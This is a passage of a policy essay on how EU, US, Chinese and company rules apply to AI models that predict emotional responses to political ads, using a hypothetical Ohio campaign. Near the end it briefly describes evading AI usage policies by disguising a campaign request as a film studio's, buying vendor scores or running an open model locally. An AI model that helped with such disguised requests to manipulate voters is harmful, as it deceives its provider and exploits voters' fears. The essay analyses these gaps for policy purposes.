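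If the party shows everyone the same advertisement, the consent rules don't apply, because it isn't using personal data to decide who sees it. It still has to name the sponsor, but it can keep the eleven rejected scripts and their scores secret. If it targets anxious parents online, it needs their explicit consent, and it may be barred from targeting them at all if it inferred their anxiety from health data. The consent rules protect people from being targeted for their weaknesses, but they do much less to limit persuasion, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal data made chatbots only slightly more persuasive.

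Google and Meta decided to stop carrying political advertising in the EU before the regulation applied in full, citing legal uncertainty and the difficulty of complying. The party therefore can't buy space on Facebook or YouTube for its hospital advertisement. It can still post the video on its own page, where the platform's ranking system determines how many people see it. The withdrawal ends paid political targeting on these services but may make parties more dependent on predicted engagement, which tends to favour angry and hostile political posts. Researchers also lose the information the platforms would have published about paid advertisements.

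The Digital Services Act deals with ranking. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate. They must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. A researcher could use that access to study whether a platform's ranking system favours frightening political videos. But the duties apply only to platforms, so the researcher couldn't use them to get the party's fear scores or test its vendor's predictor.

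Enforcement has been slow. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. According to a report cited by Tsirtsis and colleagues, every platform had dropped a voluntary commitment to support an independent body that would help researchers get data.

### The argument that AI writing tools are unregulated

Tsirtsis and colleagues found in experiments that AI editing tools shift the opinions in people's posts, and they argue that such shifts are legal in the EU. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they test them, but it is unclear whether this includes testing for political slant. Developers of the most powerful models must also reduce systemic risks, but the researchers doubt that a slanted edit would count as one. The election entry in the EU's list of high-risk uses doesn't apply either, because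 the tools' makers don't intend to influence votes.

The researchers also doubt that a court would currently treat slanted edits as a systemic risk under the Digital Services Act. They think the edits could harm public debate and freedom of expression, but that nobody has yet shown this well enough. In the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, their co-author Sandra Wachter calls this a form of influence "the law has yet to catch up with".

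They are probably right about the AI Act, although they wrongly describe it as not yet in force. Their reading of the Digital Services Act may be too pessimistic, because platforms have to assess foreseeable effects on elections as well as proven ones. A simulation in which small edits add up to a large shift in opinion is a reason to investigate. A regulator could ask LinkedIn or X to test an editing tool for slant without first proving that it had changed votes.

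The law would also treat a deliberate slant differently. If the party gave supporters a tool that made their posts about hospitals more frightening, the tool could well be high-risk. The slant would be intended, unlike any slant from an ordinary editing tool, and other voters would read the output directly.

### Predicted brain responses

Suppose the party instead uses a brain-encoding model such as TRIBE v2 and picks the script with the strongest predicted amygdala response. Several American states have laws on neural data, which is information about the activity of a person's nervous system. California's law, in effect since January 2025, covers information produced by measuring this activity and excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. Colorado's 2024 law also covers only measured data, and only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people.

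These laws would not cover the party's prediction, because nobody has measured a viewer's brain and the prediction describes a typical viewer rather than an identifiable person. The laws could protect the people whose scans trained the model, if the organisation holding those scans is subject to them. They could also apply to a model built from one voter's scans, because building it would require measuring that voter's brain.

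UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It is broader than the state laws and also addresses data such as eye movements when someone uses them to infer a person's mental state. But it isn't binding, and it still mainly concerns data from people's bodies. A government could use the recommendation's principles on autonomy and manipulation to justify writing its own law on predicted responses.

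Extending neural-data laws to predictions of brain activity might not help voters much. A political party could arrive at the same advertisement without those predictions by asking a language model which script is most frightening. A rule about choosing political messages for the fear they cause would cover both methods.

### Free speech in the United States

In the Ohio case, no federal law stops the campaign from choosing its most frightening true script, though the advertisement must state who paid for it. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules for AI and said that the existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate or party applies whatever the technology. The same year, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the law on automated calls, so callers generally need consent to use them.

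More than half of US states have passed laws on deceptive AI-made images, audio or video in elections. Many require a label, and some ban such material shortly before a vote. State privacy laws give people some control over their data, but they apply mainly to businesses, and many exempt non-profit organisations. Neither kind of law was written for truthful advertisements that a campaign chose for their emotional effect.

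A state that tried to ban the use of response-predicting AI models to steer public opinion and emotion would probably lose in court, because the First Amendment gives political speech very strong protection. The Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in 1995, and a federal appeals court struck down the state's law against false campaign statements in 2016. Since Ohio can't enforce a general ban on campaign lies, it would have great difficulty banning true statements that frighten people.

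Courts could also strike down limits on the data used to create advertisements. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using pharmacy records to market their products to doctors. The Court treated the law as a restriction on speech, partly because it singled out marketing. A law against using voter data to make political messages more persuasive would face a similar objection.

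Disclosure rules have a better chance of surviving in court. The Supreme Court has upheld rules that make political advertisers identify themselves, and a state could argue that voters also need to know how a campaign chose its message. But an appeals court ruled in 2019 that Maryland couldn't make newspapers publish details about the political advertisements on their websites. A disclosure law would probably be easier to defend if it applied to the campaign rather than to whoever carries the advertisement.

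Other democracies allow much stricter limits. Britain bans paid political advertising on television and radio, and the European Court of Human Rights narrowly upheld that ban in 2013. A British party couldn't buy television time for the hospital advertisement, no matter how it chose the script.

### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China has regulated recommendation algorithms since March 2022. Online services must let users switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags that describe their interests. They may not design algorithms that encourage addiction, or use fake accounts and manipulated rankings to influence public opinion. Services that can influence public opinion must also file details of their algorithms with the government and undergo a security assessment.

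On paper, Chinese users have more control over their feeds than American users do. But the rules that give them this control also require platforms to promote mainstream values, which leaves room for steering in a direction the government approves of. The rules don't require platforms to treat frightening messages for and against a government policy equally, and they give the public no means of stopping the kind of state propaganda system that GoLaxy's documents describe. The authorities publish a list of registered algorithms, but the regulator that receives the full details answers to the government, not to an independent body.

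### What AI companies forbid

Developers of general-purpose AI models can follow an EU code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess. It describes this as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

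The code covers models that pose a systemic risk, and EU law presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Kolluri and colleagues built their best predictor of experiments from Qwen2.5-14B, which has about 14.7 billion adjustable settings and was trained on roughly 18 trillion word fragments. By the usual rule of six calculations per setting per fragment, training Qwen2.5-14B took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ calculations (6 × 14.7 billion × 18 trillion), less than a fifth of the threshold. A small model can predict reactions well without being powerful in general, so a limit based on computing power is a poor way to identify risky response predictors.

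Google DeepMind's safety framework includes a warning level for harmful manipulation, which the company describes as exploratory. King says it is meant to identify models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in "direct human-AI interactions", in ways that could cause severe harm. Voters in the hospital case never interact with the model, so it could be very good at choosing frightening advertisements without reaching this level, even if millions of people saw them.

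OpenAI used to track persuasion alongside dangers such as biological weapons in its Preparedness Framework, and rated GPT-4o a borderline medium risk for persuasion. It removed the category in April 2025. The revised framework focuses on risks of severe harm that are plausible, measurable, new, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

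A reasonable argument for this change is that political persuasion usually works gradually and depends on who sends the message, so testing the model alone can't show how much harm it will do. But usage rules take effect only after the company has built and released the model. A tracked category could oblige the company to measure the model's persuasiveness before then and add safeguards if it was too high.

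OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies ban political campaigning and lobbying. If the Ohio campaign used an OpenAI model to score its scripts, it would break these rules even though every script was true. Anthropic's September 2025 policy permits more political work but bans deception and voter targeting. The Ohio campaign might be allowed to use Claude to compare scripts for a general audience, but not to find anxious parents. The strictest limit on the campaign is therefore in OpenAI's contract, which the company can change at any time.

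Such a contract is also easy to get around. Campaign staff could remove the candidate's name and ask which of twelve stories about a hospital is most frightening, so that the request looks like one from a film studio. The campaign could also buy scores from a vendor without knowing which model produced them, or run Qwen2.5-14B on its own computer under a licence that doesn't forbid political campaigning.

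### Proposals for outside oversight

A rule could require independent ethics boards to review large experiments on people's emotions or political opinions before they begin, whoever runs them. It would have covered Facebook's emotion experiment and could have made the Zurich committee's advice binding. But a sender could avoid review by not running an experiment. If the Ohio campaign sent its top-scoring script to everyone, without a comparison group, it would expose more people to the script and learn less about the harm.

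Requiring review when a project affects many people, rather than when it has a control group, would close this loophole. But it would also let the board delay ordinary political advertising during an election. Review is easier to justify for platforms that alter feeds and for covert experiments than for advertisements that openly come from a candidate.

A public register would let voters and opponents see all twelve scripts, their scores and what the predictor was asked to maximise. Campaigns would object that this reveals their strategy, and a campaign that generated a thousand scripts could hide the important ones among the rest. The register would also help people build better predictors. If 200 campaigns each published twelve scripts with measured effects, anyone could train a model on 2,400 advertisements, nearly four times as many as Hewitt and colleagues analysed.

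One compromise might be for the campaign to immediately publish the script it chose, the number it rejected and what it was selecting for, and to give the rest to an auditor. Voters would then learn before they voted that the campaign had chosen the most frightening of twelve scripts.

Independent auditors with access to the model and the rejected scripts could test whether the model favours false, misleading or distressing messages. Such tests need thousands of participants, so testing every campaign in the weeks before an election is impractical. Auditing vendors between elections, using scripts from many clients, makes more sense.

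The main objection to audits is that a government that controlled the auditor's appointment could abuse the information the auditor held, including rival parties' plans and possibly data about their voters. An auditor chosen and paid by the vendor would have a reason to be lenient. Parties could jointly appoint and fund an auditor, but covert state operations would never submit to an audit.

Finally, developers could keep accurate predictors on their own servers, check who uses them and refuse requests to find the most harmful message. This would be more effective than a licence condition on a model that anyone can download, but it would make independent testing harder. Sahu and Pandey were able to check TRIBE's predictions against YouTube replays because they could download the model. TRIBE v2 also cost a modest amount to train, so a determined sender could probably build a replacement.

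Limits on releasing predictors would make the most difference for those trained on data that others can't get, such as a platform's records of what hundreds of millions of people watched. But platforms already keep those predictors private and use them every day to decide what the public sees.
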